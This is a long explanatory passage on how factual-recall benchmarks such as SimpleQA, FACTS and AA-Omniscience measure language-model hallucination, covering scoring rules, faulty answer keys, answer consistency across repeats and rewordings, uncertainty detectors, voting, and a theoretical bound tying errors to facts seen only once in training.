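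The team cut the set to 1,000 questions. They first removed questions that shared a source or closely resembled one another, which left 2,664. Next they dropped questions whose sources restrict how AI developers may use their content, and balanced the topics and answer types. Then, where sources conflicted, they corrected the answer key or deleted the question. They also allowed a margin of error on numerical answers. For example, the original key lists 8,282 UN Volunteers serving in 2019, and the original grader marked 8,333 as wrong. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365.

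Cleaning made the test easier, so the team compensated by keeping the hardest questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score rose from 54.0% to 58.4% as the team removed conflicting items and added the number ranges, then fell to 55.6% after the final cut. This was still the best result in the paper, ahead of GPT-5's 52.3%. Models' average score was almost the same on the new set as on the old, but Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.4 points and o4-mini gained 2.9. A gap of two or three points between models on SimpleQA can therefore depend on which questions the test includes.

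Another group at Google wanted questions closer to what people ask. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes four tests, including FACTS Parametric, which measures recall without search. Its 2,104 questions cover topics in which many users had shown interest. However, the team deliberately chose the least popular of the eligible topics, then kept only questions that were difficult for a set of open-source models. Wikipedia supports every answer, so every model has probably had a chance to learn it. Half the questions are private, to prevent developers from training on them.

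Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of FACTS Parametric correctly, GPT-5 55.8% and Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6%. These scores measure accuracy, which counts abstentions the same as errors. Claude models of that period often abstained. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 declined 65% of the questions and got 54% of the rest right, about the same as GPT-5's success rate on the questions it attempted. Claude's low score on FACTS may therefore be partly due to caution rather than a lack of knowledge.

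AA-Omniscience addresses this by penalizing wrong answers. It was made by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, business, software, the humanities and science. A program running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, checked them for ambiguity and filtered them for difficulty by testing them on models from many companies. One question asks how many million Btu of heat a short ton of coal coke yields. The answer is 24.8, and the grader marks "25" as partially correct.

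Before each question, the prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The main score, first called the Omniscience Index and now the Net Score, is

100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

which runs from −100 to 100. A guess raises it, on average, only if the guess is more likely right than wrong. Artificial Analysis reports accuracy and hallucination rate alongside it. Partial answers count as "not right" in the hallucination rate but not as wrong.

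When the test came out in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. A program that abstained every time would have scored zero and ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a weakness of the score, though no model came close to abstaining every time. The one that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions. They also acknowledge that having GPT-5 write the questions might favour GPT-5 and related models.

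### Scores from November 2025 to late 2026

Artificial Analysis keeps a public leaderboard for AA-Omniscience and changed the question set in October 2026. Version 1 is the original set of 6,000 questions. The 2026 leaderboards are undated, so the dates below are approximate, based on the models listed.

| Time | Version | Highest accuracy | Highest right minus wrong | Lowest hallucination rate |
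|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1 | 39% (Grok 4, GPT-5) | 5 (Claude 4.1 Opus) | 26% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) |
| Early 2026 | 1 | 56% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 25% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) |
| Spring 2026 | 1 | 57% (GPT-5.5) | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 17% (Grok 4.20) |
| Shortly before the change | 1 | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) | 1% (MiniCPM5-1B) |
| Late 2026 | 1.1 | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 67 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 4% (Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon) |

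The last row isn't directly comparable with the others. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company dropped questions that most models could answer and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and fixed others that were ambiguous or wrong. It also replaced the grader, a Gemini model, with GPT-5.6 Luna.

The safest comparison over time is within version 1, where the best accuracy rose from 39% to 67% in less than a year. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that most models score lower on the new questions than on the old ones. Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 79%, would therefore probably have scored higher on the original test.

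The table can also mislead about hallucination, because the three leaders in a row are often three different models. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model, got 79% of questions right and had a net score of 67, so it got about 12% wrong and abstained or gave partial answers on 9%. When it failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 57% of the time, which is its hallucination rate. In November 2025, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% and was wrong on about 49% of all questions. Since then, the share of questions answered wrongly has fallen by about three quarters, even though the questions have become harder, while the hallucination rate of the most accurate model has fallen by less than a third. Most of the gain for someone who uses the best model comes from its greater knowledge.

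A hallucination rate can also fall with no gain in knowledge. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard in early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had 56% accuracy and a 91% hallucination rate, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 55% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate. Multiplying each hallucination rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives wrong answers on 40% of questions for the older model and 22% for the newer one. On net, abstentions and partial answers replaced nearly half of the wrong answers. This is an improvement for users, but it doesn't involve correcting a false belief or averaging out guesses.

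Some of the lowest hallucination rates in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* belong to very small models. MiniCPM5-1B, whose name indicates about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the last leaderboard for version 1, and LFM3-1.7B came just behind the two Gemini 4 models on version 1.1. But small models as a group aren't cautious. In the early 2026 results, Gemma 3's 270-million-parameter version got 1% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 32%, while its 4-billion-parameter version got 8% right and had a rate of 99%. How readily a model abstains seems to depend much more on its training than on its size.

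By spring 2026 the top accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* had hardly moved, with GPT-5.5 one point above Gemini 3 Pro. The next generation of models then added ten points on the same questions, so factual recall had not levelled off at a little under 60%, as the earlier scores might have suggested.

### What else can move a score

Search is the most obvious factor that can change a score. Haas and colleagues found that models with search tools scored almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, so they recommend the test only for models working from memory. Kalai and colleagues mention models with nearly 100% accuracy on SimpleQA. These presumably had search, since the best model without it scored about 55% that year. Scores achieved with search provide little information about the errors in a model's weights.

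Even without search, a model can answer many more questions correctly when it reasons more before answering. In the early 2026 results, GPT-5 got 28% of AA-Omniscience right on its minimal reasoning setting and 41% on its high one. Gemini 3 Pro got 47% on low and 56% on high. The models had no outside text to consult, so they must have been able to produce at least some of the facts they missed on the lower setting. An error on one setting is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the fact.

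A score may also come from more than one model. The leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.2 with "Default Fallback", and an earlier entry for Claude Fable 5 lists Opus 4.8 as the fallback. These labels suggest that a second model answered some of the questions when the first did not. The leaderboard doesn't show how many, so the 79% is best read as the score of a product. A score from a mixture of two models is hard to use in a study of how errors change with the number of parameters.

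Graders add some noise too. If a model says it doesn't know who devised a thought experiment but names two philosophers who might have, the AA-Omniscience grader counts the answer as not attempted. The original SimpleQA instructions treat a similar list of candidates as incorrect, and SimpleQA Verified changed the rule to "not attempted". The same behaviour therefore adds to a model's hallucination rate only under the original SimpleQA rule. Published tables also contain mistakes. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives Claude 4.1 Opus a hallucination rate of 48%, but the early 2026 leaderboard listed it at 0%. The 0% was almost certainly a missing value, so the table above leaves it out.

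Contamination is harder to spot. SimpleQA's questions and answers have been on the internet since 2024, and a model trained on them could learn who married Bernard Comrie without getting any better at recalling other linguists' spouses. A rise in its score would then look like a general reduction in bias, even though only these answers had changed. The usual defence is to keep some questions private. In October 2026, 86 models had almost the same scores on the public and private questions of AA-Omniscience version 1.1, with a mean difference of 0.2 points. Against that baseline, a much higher score on the public questions would suggest that a later model had been trained on them.

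### How the choice of questions shapes the errors

GPT-4o answered 61% of SimpleQA questions incorrectly, but that figure doesn't measure its error rate in ordinary use, because the annotators discarded questions that all four models they tested could answer. Later benchmarks also select for difficulty. AA-Omniscience covers facts that only an expert would know, and FACTS Parametric keeps questions that open-source models found difficult. Scores on all three benchmarks are useful for comparing models on hard questions. Estimating everyday error would require a random sample of everyday questions, including easy ones.

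The way questions are selected also affects which kinds of error are in the test. If four models each answer a question correctly on 80% of independent tries, so that all their errors are lapses, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, and the question would usually pass SimpleQA's filter. Haas and colleagues used a stricter filter in several of their steps. Among questions that shared a source, for instance, they preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. At the same 80% accuracy, the question would meet that condition only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the time. A question on which every model had a fixed error would pass both filters every time.

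The stricter filter therefore favours questions that models almost never answer correctly, whether their errors are fixed or scattered, and tends to exclude lapses. If the measured proportions of bias and variance differed between SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified, the filters alone might explain the difference. The effect should be weaker for newer models, which were not used to select the questions, but models from different companies often fail on the same questions.

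As models improve, faulty answer keys account for a larger share of their measured errors. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer in the key and that a model never gives that answer. If the model gets 90% of the other 970 questions right, it has 97 real errors and 30 false ones, so faulty keys account for about a quarter of its measured errors. If it gets 99% of the 970 right, it has about 10 real errors, and the same 30 false ones make up about three quarters. Its measured error rate can't fall below 3%, however good the model becomes.

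These grading errors would look just like persistent bias, because the grader marks the same correct answer wrong every time. As models improved, they would seem to make fewer but more consistent errors, which is also what we would expect if scale removed variance and left bias behind. Before drawing that conclusion from a benchmark, a researcher would need to check by hand the questions on which the best models are consistently marked wrong.

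The true share of faulty answer keys may be higher than OpenAI's 3%. Haas and colleagues looked for conflicting sources among 1,218 questions and removed 145 of them, or 12%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Google team used a different method and removed some questions for being ambiguous. The filter, which selects questions that several models get wrong, probably also raised the share of faulty keys, since every good model appears to fail a question whose key is wrong.

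### What a count of errors cannot separate

All of these benchmarks count each wrong answer as one error, so a treaty date that is off by a day counts as much as an invented court ruling. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, scored the answers of 21 open models to 10,000 questions for severity, from 0 for a correct answer to 4 for a confident fabrication. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B had the same error rate, 58.6%, but their errors differed in severity. According to the fitted curves, with each additional point of severity the number of errors fell to about 22% of its previous level for DeepSeek and about 8% for Ministral, so a larger share of DeepSeek's serious errors were very serious.

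The exact ranking of models by severity is unreliable. When Wang merged the scale's nine levels into five, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.16 with the old one. Still, models with equal error rates can plainly differ in how much harm their errors do. Severity is also separate from bias and variance. A model can invent a different court ruling on every try, which is a serious error that varies, or get the same date wrong by a day every time, which is a minor error that persists. Wang collected only one answer to each question, so the results can't show which errors persist.

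Leaderboards are also a poor guide to the effect of scale. Jackson and colleagues found that, among models whose sizes are public, larger ones tended to have higher accuracy but not consistently lower hallucination rates. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because models on a leaderboard usually also differ in their training text and in how their developers taught them to abstain. In November 2025, Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than some larger versions of Kimi K2, mainly because it guessed less.

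Testers usually record only one answer per question, which is the most serious limit on what these benchmarks can show about bias and variance. Imagine three models that each get 40% of 3,000 questions right and never abstain. The first always gets the same 1,200 questions right and always gives the same wrong answers to the rest. The second also gets a fixed set of 1,200 right every time, but its wrong answer to each of the others changes on every try. The third answers each question correctly on 40% of tries, and its remaining answers are spread thinly over many wrong ones. All three would get the same accuracy, F-score, hallucination rate and net score. Taking each model's most common answer over many tries would leave the first two at about 40% and bring the third close to 100%.

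Running the whole benchmark again and comparing the totals wouldn't help much. The first two models would get exactly 40% on each run, and the third would typically vary by less than one percentage point, because luck on so many questions nearly cancels out. Artificial Analysis tried ten repetitions on a sample of models, found that its index barely changed, and settled on a single run. A single run is sensible for ranking models, but individual answers can change every time even when the total is stable. Detecting those changes requires comparing repeated answers to each question, which Wei and colleagues collected for SimpleQA by asking models the same questions 100 times.

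## What happens when the same question is repeated or reworded

Wei and colleagues asked several OpenAI models the same SimpleQA questions 100 times each, at a temperature of 1. They took each model's most frequent answer to each question and checked it against the key. In all the models, answers that came up more often were more likely to be right. For o1-preview, frequency roughly matched accuracy, so an answer that it gave on 60 of the 100 tries had about a 60% chance of being right. The match was looser for o1-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

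A repeated answer is therefore more likely to be true, but it can still be false. At o1-preview's level of calibration, an answer that came up on 95 tries would be wrong for about one question in 20. Those wrong answers are the nearest thing to fixed errors in the experiment. If the most common answer came up on only 20 tries, it would be wrong for about four questions in five. Voting wouldn't correct those errors, because the wrong answer is already the most common one.

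If a model's answer frequencies match its accuracy, bias and variance contribute equally to its error under the Brier score. Suppose that on each of many questions a model gives one answer on 70% of tries and another on 30%, and that the more frequent answer is right for 70% of the questions and the other answer for the rest. The variance is 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.42 on every question. The bias² is 0.18 where the frequent answer is right and 0.98 where it is wrong, which also averages 0.42. Overconfidence increases bias's share of the error. If the model split its tries 90 to 10 and the frequent answer was still right for only 70% of the questions, the bias² would average 0.50 and the variance would be 0.18, giving an error-incoherence (variance's share of the error) of 0.26.

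By this reasoning, o1-preview's error-incoherence on SimpleQA was probably near 0.5. The published plot isn't enough to confirm this, because it shows calibration only for the most frequent answers, and the calculation assumes that all answers are calibrated. The team also grouped answers by their exact text, so a model that phrased the same answer in two ways looks less consistent than it was. Most importantly, the models date from 2024, and OpenAI has replaced them several times since.

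Wei and colleagues also prompted the models to state their confidence as a percentage, and these percentages were consistently higher than the models' actual accuracy. For o1-preview, at least, how often the model repeated an answer was a better guide to accuracy than its stated confidence.

### Changing the prompt

Repeating one wording 100 times can't reveal errors that depend on the wording. Ganesh and colleagues instead varied the prompt and did no sampling. They used multiple-choice questions, calculated how probable a model found each option, and counted the most probable option as its answer. The same prompt therefore always gives the same answer, so any change in the answer must come from the prompt. They tested 16 models on eight benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, they shuffled the options, shuffled the solved examples that came before the question, or paraphrased the text.

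They call this "prompt multiplicity" and measure it in two ways. A benchmark's ambiguity is the share of its questions that get different answers under at least two forms of the prompt. A question's self-consistency is the chance of agreement described in the second section, and the question counts as stable if that chance is at least 0.8. If a model switches between two answers, it has to give one of them on about 89% of the forms to reach 0.8.

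Ambiguity is a much stricter measure, because a single different answer makes a question count as ambiguous. If a model gives its main answer on 95% of forms, the question is stable by the 0.8 rule, but the model still has a 40% chance of giving at least one different answer over ten forms. A high ambiguity score therefore doesn't mean that the model guessed blindly on every question it counts.

Llama2-13B-Chat changed its answer to 60.5% of Med-HALT's medical questions when the prompt was varied. This share is called the ambiguity. The model's accuracy was about 35%, with a standard deviation across prompts of less than half a percentage point, so anyone looking only at accuracy would have missed these changes. Llama3-8B-Instruct had almost the same accuracy but an ambiguity of 31%.

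Accuracy also overstated how many questions the models could answer dependably. On TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, accuracy was typically 25% to 30%, but the models gave a stable right answer to only 15% to 20% of the questions.

The ambiguity scores also reflect the contrast between persistent errors on TruthfulQA and changeable ones on Med-HALT. For the largest models of each family, the scores ranged from 17% to 23% on TruthfulQA and from 31% to 61% on Med-HALT. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that the models had learned the misconceptions in TruthfulQA from the web but were effectively guessing at the medical questions.

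This is plausible, but the researchers shuffled the solved examples on TruthfulQA and the answer options on Med-HALT. Shuffling options can change an answer for reasons unrelated to medicine. A model that always picks the first option will name different drugs as the order changes, even though its behaviour is consistent. Ding (2026), as summarised by Althoubi (2026) in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that shuffling the options on hard science questions cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. Some of the apparent randomness on Med-HALT may therefore come from a fixed preference for certain positions.

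The models are also old and small by current standards. The largest has 30 billion parameters, and the newest are Llama 3 models from 2024. As Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge, multiple choice also differs from ordinary use, such as asking a chatbot for someone's birthday, because the prompt always includes the right answer.

### Looking for a wording that works

Kim and colleagues tested open questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. When a model's first answer was wrong, they tried 30 paraphrases that added no hints, combined with several instructions and five sampling settings. They labeled each question by whether any attempt produced the right answer. About ten paraphrases were enough to settle the labels, because the agreement between these labels and those from all 30 reached about 0.8, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

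The team ran the sorting twice. The second time, one of the model's instructions was to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The table shows the share of each type of question and the average results of seven detection and correction methods that rely on a model's uncertainty.

| | Never right, no doubt expressed | Right at least once | Never right, some doubt expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions | 36% | 62% | 2% |
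| Share with "I don't know" invited | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Errors that the detectors missed | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Errors missed with "I don't know" invited | 50% | 36% | 31% |
| Flagged errors corrected | 4% | 30% | 0% |
| Flagged errors corrected with "I don't know" invited | 2% | 30% | Under 1% |

Inviting doubt moved nearly all the questions in the first column to the third, which suggests that most of the errors no rewording could fix were guesses rather than settled false beliefs. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a single "I don't know" among all the variants is enough to move a question, even if the model answered confidently on every other try. The researchers also assembled the questions specially for the study, so the shares don't show how common each type is in ordinary use.

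The detectors varied so much that a difference between 34% and 36% is not meaningful, and even the rise to 50% is uncertain. The gap in correction is much clearer. Of the 14 methods studied, only those that brought in outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of the errors on questions the model never got right, about 20%. Even these methods did better on questions it sometimes got right. Kim and colleagues suspect the added text often lacked the fact the model needed.

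As the first section noted, a lucky guess looks the same in this test as a fact the model can reach. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. The test would therefore label almost every guess on multiple-choice questions as accessible knowledge.

Lucky guesses are less likely on open questions, but a model that chose at random among 20 plausible years would still give the right one at least once in 30 tries about 79% of the time. Stable labels don't rule out guessing, since a guesser's label would become stable too.

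The success rate is more informative than a single success. The median rates given in the first section, 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama, are about what a model would get by picking at random from six to eight candidate answers. At 17%, five of the 30 rewordings produce the right answer, so it wins a vote only if the wrong answers vary enough that none of them comes up five times or more.

Repeating the same wording produces far fewer of these mixed cases. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) took six answers per question from small Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, one at temperature zero and five at 0.5. Llama 3.1 8B got all six right on 66% of TriviaQA questions, got all six wrong on 31%, and gave a mix of right and wrong answers on only 3%. On a harder set of questions that people had typed into Google, the mixed share was still about 5% for each model.

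Kim and colleagues used different questions and many more tries, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But the gap between 3% and 62% is large enough to suggest that a few low-temperature samples of one wording miss much of the variation in a model's answers. A researcher who relied on such samples would label too many errors as persistent.

### Confident errors about facts the model knows

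Simhi and colleagues tried to make models fail on facts they demonstrably knew. They took only questions that a model had answered correctly all six times in their six-answer test, and changed the text around them. Some of the new prompts asked for strict accuracy, while others imitated a hesitant user or a student under pressure. With these prompts, the models missed between 4% and 14% of the questions.

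Asking the models to be accurate did not prevent errors. Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate it named the Arctic fox. After a request for accuracy, Mistral changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean, which is correct, to the Pacific.

The instruction may not be the only cause of these changes. The original test put three solved examples before each question, but the altered prompts had only one, and the missing examples could have caused some of the new errors. Either way, a user may see a model fail to recall a fact that it reliably produces in another context.

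The team then measured how certain the models were when they made these errors. They used the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and how much repeated answers differed in meaning. For each measure, they set the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors had certainty above the cut-off, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. For Mistral on the Google questions, the share was 40% by first-token probability and 20% by variation in meaning.

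These high-certainty errors tend to recur when someone repeats the same prompt, but another prompt gets the right answer every time. In the terms of the second section, the error is therefore mostly bias when the wording is fixed but includes variance when the wording changes.

High-certainty errors recur across prompts more than other errors do, but not dependably. Simhi and colleagues listed the high-certainty errors under each of several natural-sounding prompts and compared the lists in pairs. On the Google questions, 13% to 41% of the questions that appeared on at least one of the two lists appeared on both, compared with 4% to 14% for random selections of errors. Most of these questions therefore produced a high-certainty error under only one of the two prompts. A user who tries only one prompt would have no sign that another could give a different result.

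To check that these facts were stored in the model, the team adjusted the model's internal activity in a direction associated with right answers, without supplying any information. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts, but only 5% to 7% of errors where all six original answers had been wrong. The difference supports the distinction between storing a fact and being able to recall it. The largest model in the study had 27 billion parameters, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems.

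### How semantic entropy detects disagreement

The blind spot of semantic entropy, the detector from Farquhar's group, OATML, is easiest to understand from the individual steps.

The software samples ten answers at a temperature of 1 and one at a temperature of 0.1. The researchers grade only the answer sampled at 0.1, which they treat as the model's best attempt.

A second language model then groups the ten answers by meaning. It puts two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" alone doesn't imply that Paris is the capital of France, but it does when the question asks for France's capital.

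Next, the software gives each group a probability. It can add up the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers in the group or, if the developer doesn't reveal them, simply count the answers. Finally it calculates

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the groups. With natural logarithms, ten answers that all mean the same thing score 0, a split of seven to three scores 0.61, and ten different answers score 2.30. A system can abstain or look for outside evidence when the score is above a chosen limit.

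The detector works well on errors that vary from one answer to the next. When OATML asked Llama 2 Chat 70B what the protein STARD10 does, the model answered at different times that the protein regulates cell movement, a step in meiosis or the breakdown of fats. The detector gave the answer a high score and correctly flagged it.

The grouping can also raise a false alarm. Asked when BSkyB's digital service launched, the model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Both were right, but the software groups two answers together only if each implies the other. "1998" does not imply "1 October 1998", so the software counted them as a disagreement.

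The entropy formula doesn't take into account whether answers are correct. In the sotorasib example, seven answers of G12C (the right target) and three of G12D give an entropy of 0.61, and so does the reverse split. If all ten answers are G12D, the entropy is 0, the same as if all ten were G12C.

Repeating a question doesn't expose errors that the model makes every time, and how common these are depends on the model and the questions. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that Llama3-8B-Instruct gave the same output in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. The paper proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain. This would make some of these errors detectable, but it wouldn't by itself correct them.

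Tan and colleagues tested detectors separately on errors that a model repeated in every sample and on errors that varied. When the errors varied, semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 82% to 92% of the time. When the errors were repeated, this fell to between 36% and 54%, where 50% is chance. The drop is partly due to the selection of errors, because the team chose repeated errors with no variation in meaning, which is what semantic entropy measures.

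Tan and colleagues also tested a detector that doesn't use agreement between answers. They trained a "probe", a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to tell right answers from wrong ones. When they trained and tested it on the same set of questions, its success rate was 86% to 96% on varying errors and 75% to 86% on repeated ones. Repeated errors are harder to recognize even from the model's internal activity, but they are still detectable. Adding a second probe that read another model's activity raised the success rate on repeated errors to between 81% and 93%.

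Ganesh and colleagues found a similar pattern with four other detection scores. Across three benchmarks, the scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of 12 tests, but between right and wrong answers in only six. On TruthfulQA, where most errors were stable, none of the scores differed significantly between right and wrong answers.

These tests average scores for each model, so they don't measure how well a detector would work on individual answers. But they support the same practical conclusion. A low-uncertainty score means the model is likely to repeat its answer, which is useful evidence of truth only if the model's repeated answers are usually right.

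### Voting and newer models

Majority voting does the most harm when a model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer on 30% of tries and the same wrong answer on the other 70%. A vote over 64 tries will almost certainly pick the wrong answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that majority voting lowered small models' accuracy on most of the hard science problems it tested.

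Taking a majority vote over repeated answers makes the outcome on each question more certain, but it doesn't necessarily change the overall score. Suppose that on half the questions a model gives the right answer in 30% of tries and the same wrong answer in the rest, and that on the other half it is right in 70% of tries. Voting will get nearly all of the first half wrong and nearly all of the second half right, so total accuracy will stay at about 50%.

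For the effect to be strong, the wrong answers must also match each other. According to *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), they often do, because one plausible wrong answer can get most of the votes.

Voting over repeated answers may help more capable models less. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) put questions from the American law school admission test to several models five times each. On a set of 1,037 questions, the leading models gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of them, and when they were wrong, they were typically wrong all five times. Voting corrected GPT-5's answers on only 18 questions. Small models were unanimous on just 35% to 45% of questions, and voting raised their accuracy by four to five percentage points. It also replaced some of their correct answers with wrong ones. One 7-billion-parameter model gained 98 questions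 from voting but lost 58.

The models in comparisons like this one differ in size, training data and training method, so the comparisons don't show why better models make more uniform errors. Althoubi isolated one possible cause, the written reasoning that many newer models produce before they answer. Qwen3 models can run with or without this reasoning, using the same weights. Althoubi ran versions with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters both ways on five sets of mathematics and science questions, with eight answers to each question.

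Althoubi's measure is the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to a question are identical:

collision = sum over wrong answers of nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number of times that a particular one came up. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays would score 0, and a fixed error would score 1. The measure therefore separates fixed errors from scattered ones, which a count of wrong answers can't do.

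With reasoning on, the collision rate rose in all ten comparisons. On one set of graduate-level science questions, it went from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model and from 0.61 to 0.74 for the larger. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the remaining errors might have been on different, more deceptive questions. To check this, Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions where the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. Collisions still increased in all nine comparisons with enough data.

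Reasoning also reduced the share of questions that the models got wrong on more than half of their tries, from 37% to 14% averaged over the ten comparisons. On the main mathematics test, the two effects roughly cancelled, and voting corrected about a quarter of the remaining errors whether reasoning was on or off.

It isn't clear how far this applies to factual recall. A model can reach the same wrong result many times by following the same faulty argument, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning. There is direct evidence that newer models' factual errors still vary somewhat. The ask-twice method of Kalai and colleagues, described in the first section, reduced wrong answers, which wouldn't have happened if the models' factual errors had been as uniform as the errors on the law test.

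### What search does to consistency

Looking up the answer is an obvious way to address errors that repetition can't reveal, but searching can also add variation. Ganesh and colleagues added a search step to their models on two benchmarks built from Wikipedia. For each question, a program called BM25 found articles that shared words with the prompt, and the model read them before answering.

Search increased the number of stable right answers. Some questions that had received the same wrong answer under every wording now received different answers depending on the wording. A smaller number went from varying answers to a stable wrong one.

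The researchers traced much of the new instability to the search. When they paraphrased a question, BM25 often returned a different article, and it did so more often for questions with unstable answers. BM25 is especially prone to this because it matches words rather than meanings. A search engine that matched meanings might be steadier, but the experiment didn't include one.

In these cases, search has turned some of the bias into variance. This can be an improvement even when the answer is still wrong, because a user who rewords the question may now notice that the answers disagree. Voting may also become useful again if most of the wordings lead to an article with the right answer.

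## Why models guess at facts they have rarely seen

Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays do not. Kalai and colleagues used this difference to show mathematically why a model trained only on true statements will still produce false ones, and to estimate how many. They posted the argument in September 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026.

### Producing statements is at least as hard as checking them

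The argument starts with the task of telling true statements from false ones, which looks easier than answering questions. Suppose we have a fixed list of plausible statements, some valid and the rest errors. A classifier is given one statement at a time and has to label it as valid or an error. Half the time the statement is valid and comes from the same source as the training text, and the other half it is an error picked at random.

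Any language model can do this job, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Kalai and colleagues count a statement as "judged valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They then prove that

generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

Generation error is the chance that the model produces a false statement. |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of false ones, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the share of true text those statements make up.

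The proof deals separately with the classifier's two possible mistakes. The model produces a false statement above the cut-off with a probability of more than 1/|E|, but that statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the classification test. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error. For true statements below the cut-off, the proof relies on calibration. A calibrated model gives the statements below the cut-off the same total probability as they have in true text. Each valid statement among them gets at most 1/|E|, so nearly all the rest must go to false statements.

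The bound is almost exact for a single unknown birthday. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364, and every date falls just below it. The classifier therefore rejects every date, including the true one, which makes it wrong on half the test. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The generation error must then be at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

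Now suppose the model always answers 3 July, which is wrong. Its δ is 1, because it puts all its probability on a statement that never appears in true text. The right-hand side of the inequality drops to zero, so the inequality no longer implies that the model makes errors, even though it is always wrong. The inequality therefore explains errors that come from calibrated guessing, but not fixed errors that a model makes with full confidence.

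Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the cut-off, scaling those probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, which is what pretraining optimizes for. The argument therefore applies most directly to base models, which have only been pretrained.

Classification can also fail because the model is too simple. A trigram model, an old type of program, predicts each word from the previous two. After "completely out of", it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, because the pronoun that settles this is more than two words back. On a pair of such sentences, it must be wrong at least half the time. A model that uses more context removes this error, but no model can learn a birthday that is missing from its training text.

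### Facts that appear exactly once

To predict how often a model will get birthdays wrong, we need to know how many are missing from the training text. We can't count missing facts directly, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates their number from how many facts appear only once.

Suppose a small corpus mentions birthdays ten times. Four mentions are of Albert Einstein's, four are of Marie Curie's, and two other people have one mention each, in their obituaries. If we remove any one mention, the other nine still include that person's birthday unless the mention came from an obituary. Two of the ten mentions are therefore new relative to the rest, so we can expect about 20% of further mentions to be about someone new. Kalai and colleagues call the share of facts that appear only once the singleton rate.

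Their theorem for birthdays and similar facts rests on several assumptions:

- Each question has one correct answer, which is equally likely to be any of the possible answers and is unrelated to the answers to other questions.
- There is only one way to write each answer.
- The training examples are independent draws from the same mixture of questions that the model will face later.
- Every training example is either true or an abstention.

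With N training examples and a singleton rate of s, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%

error ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays it is 364.

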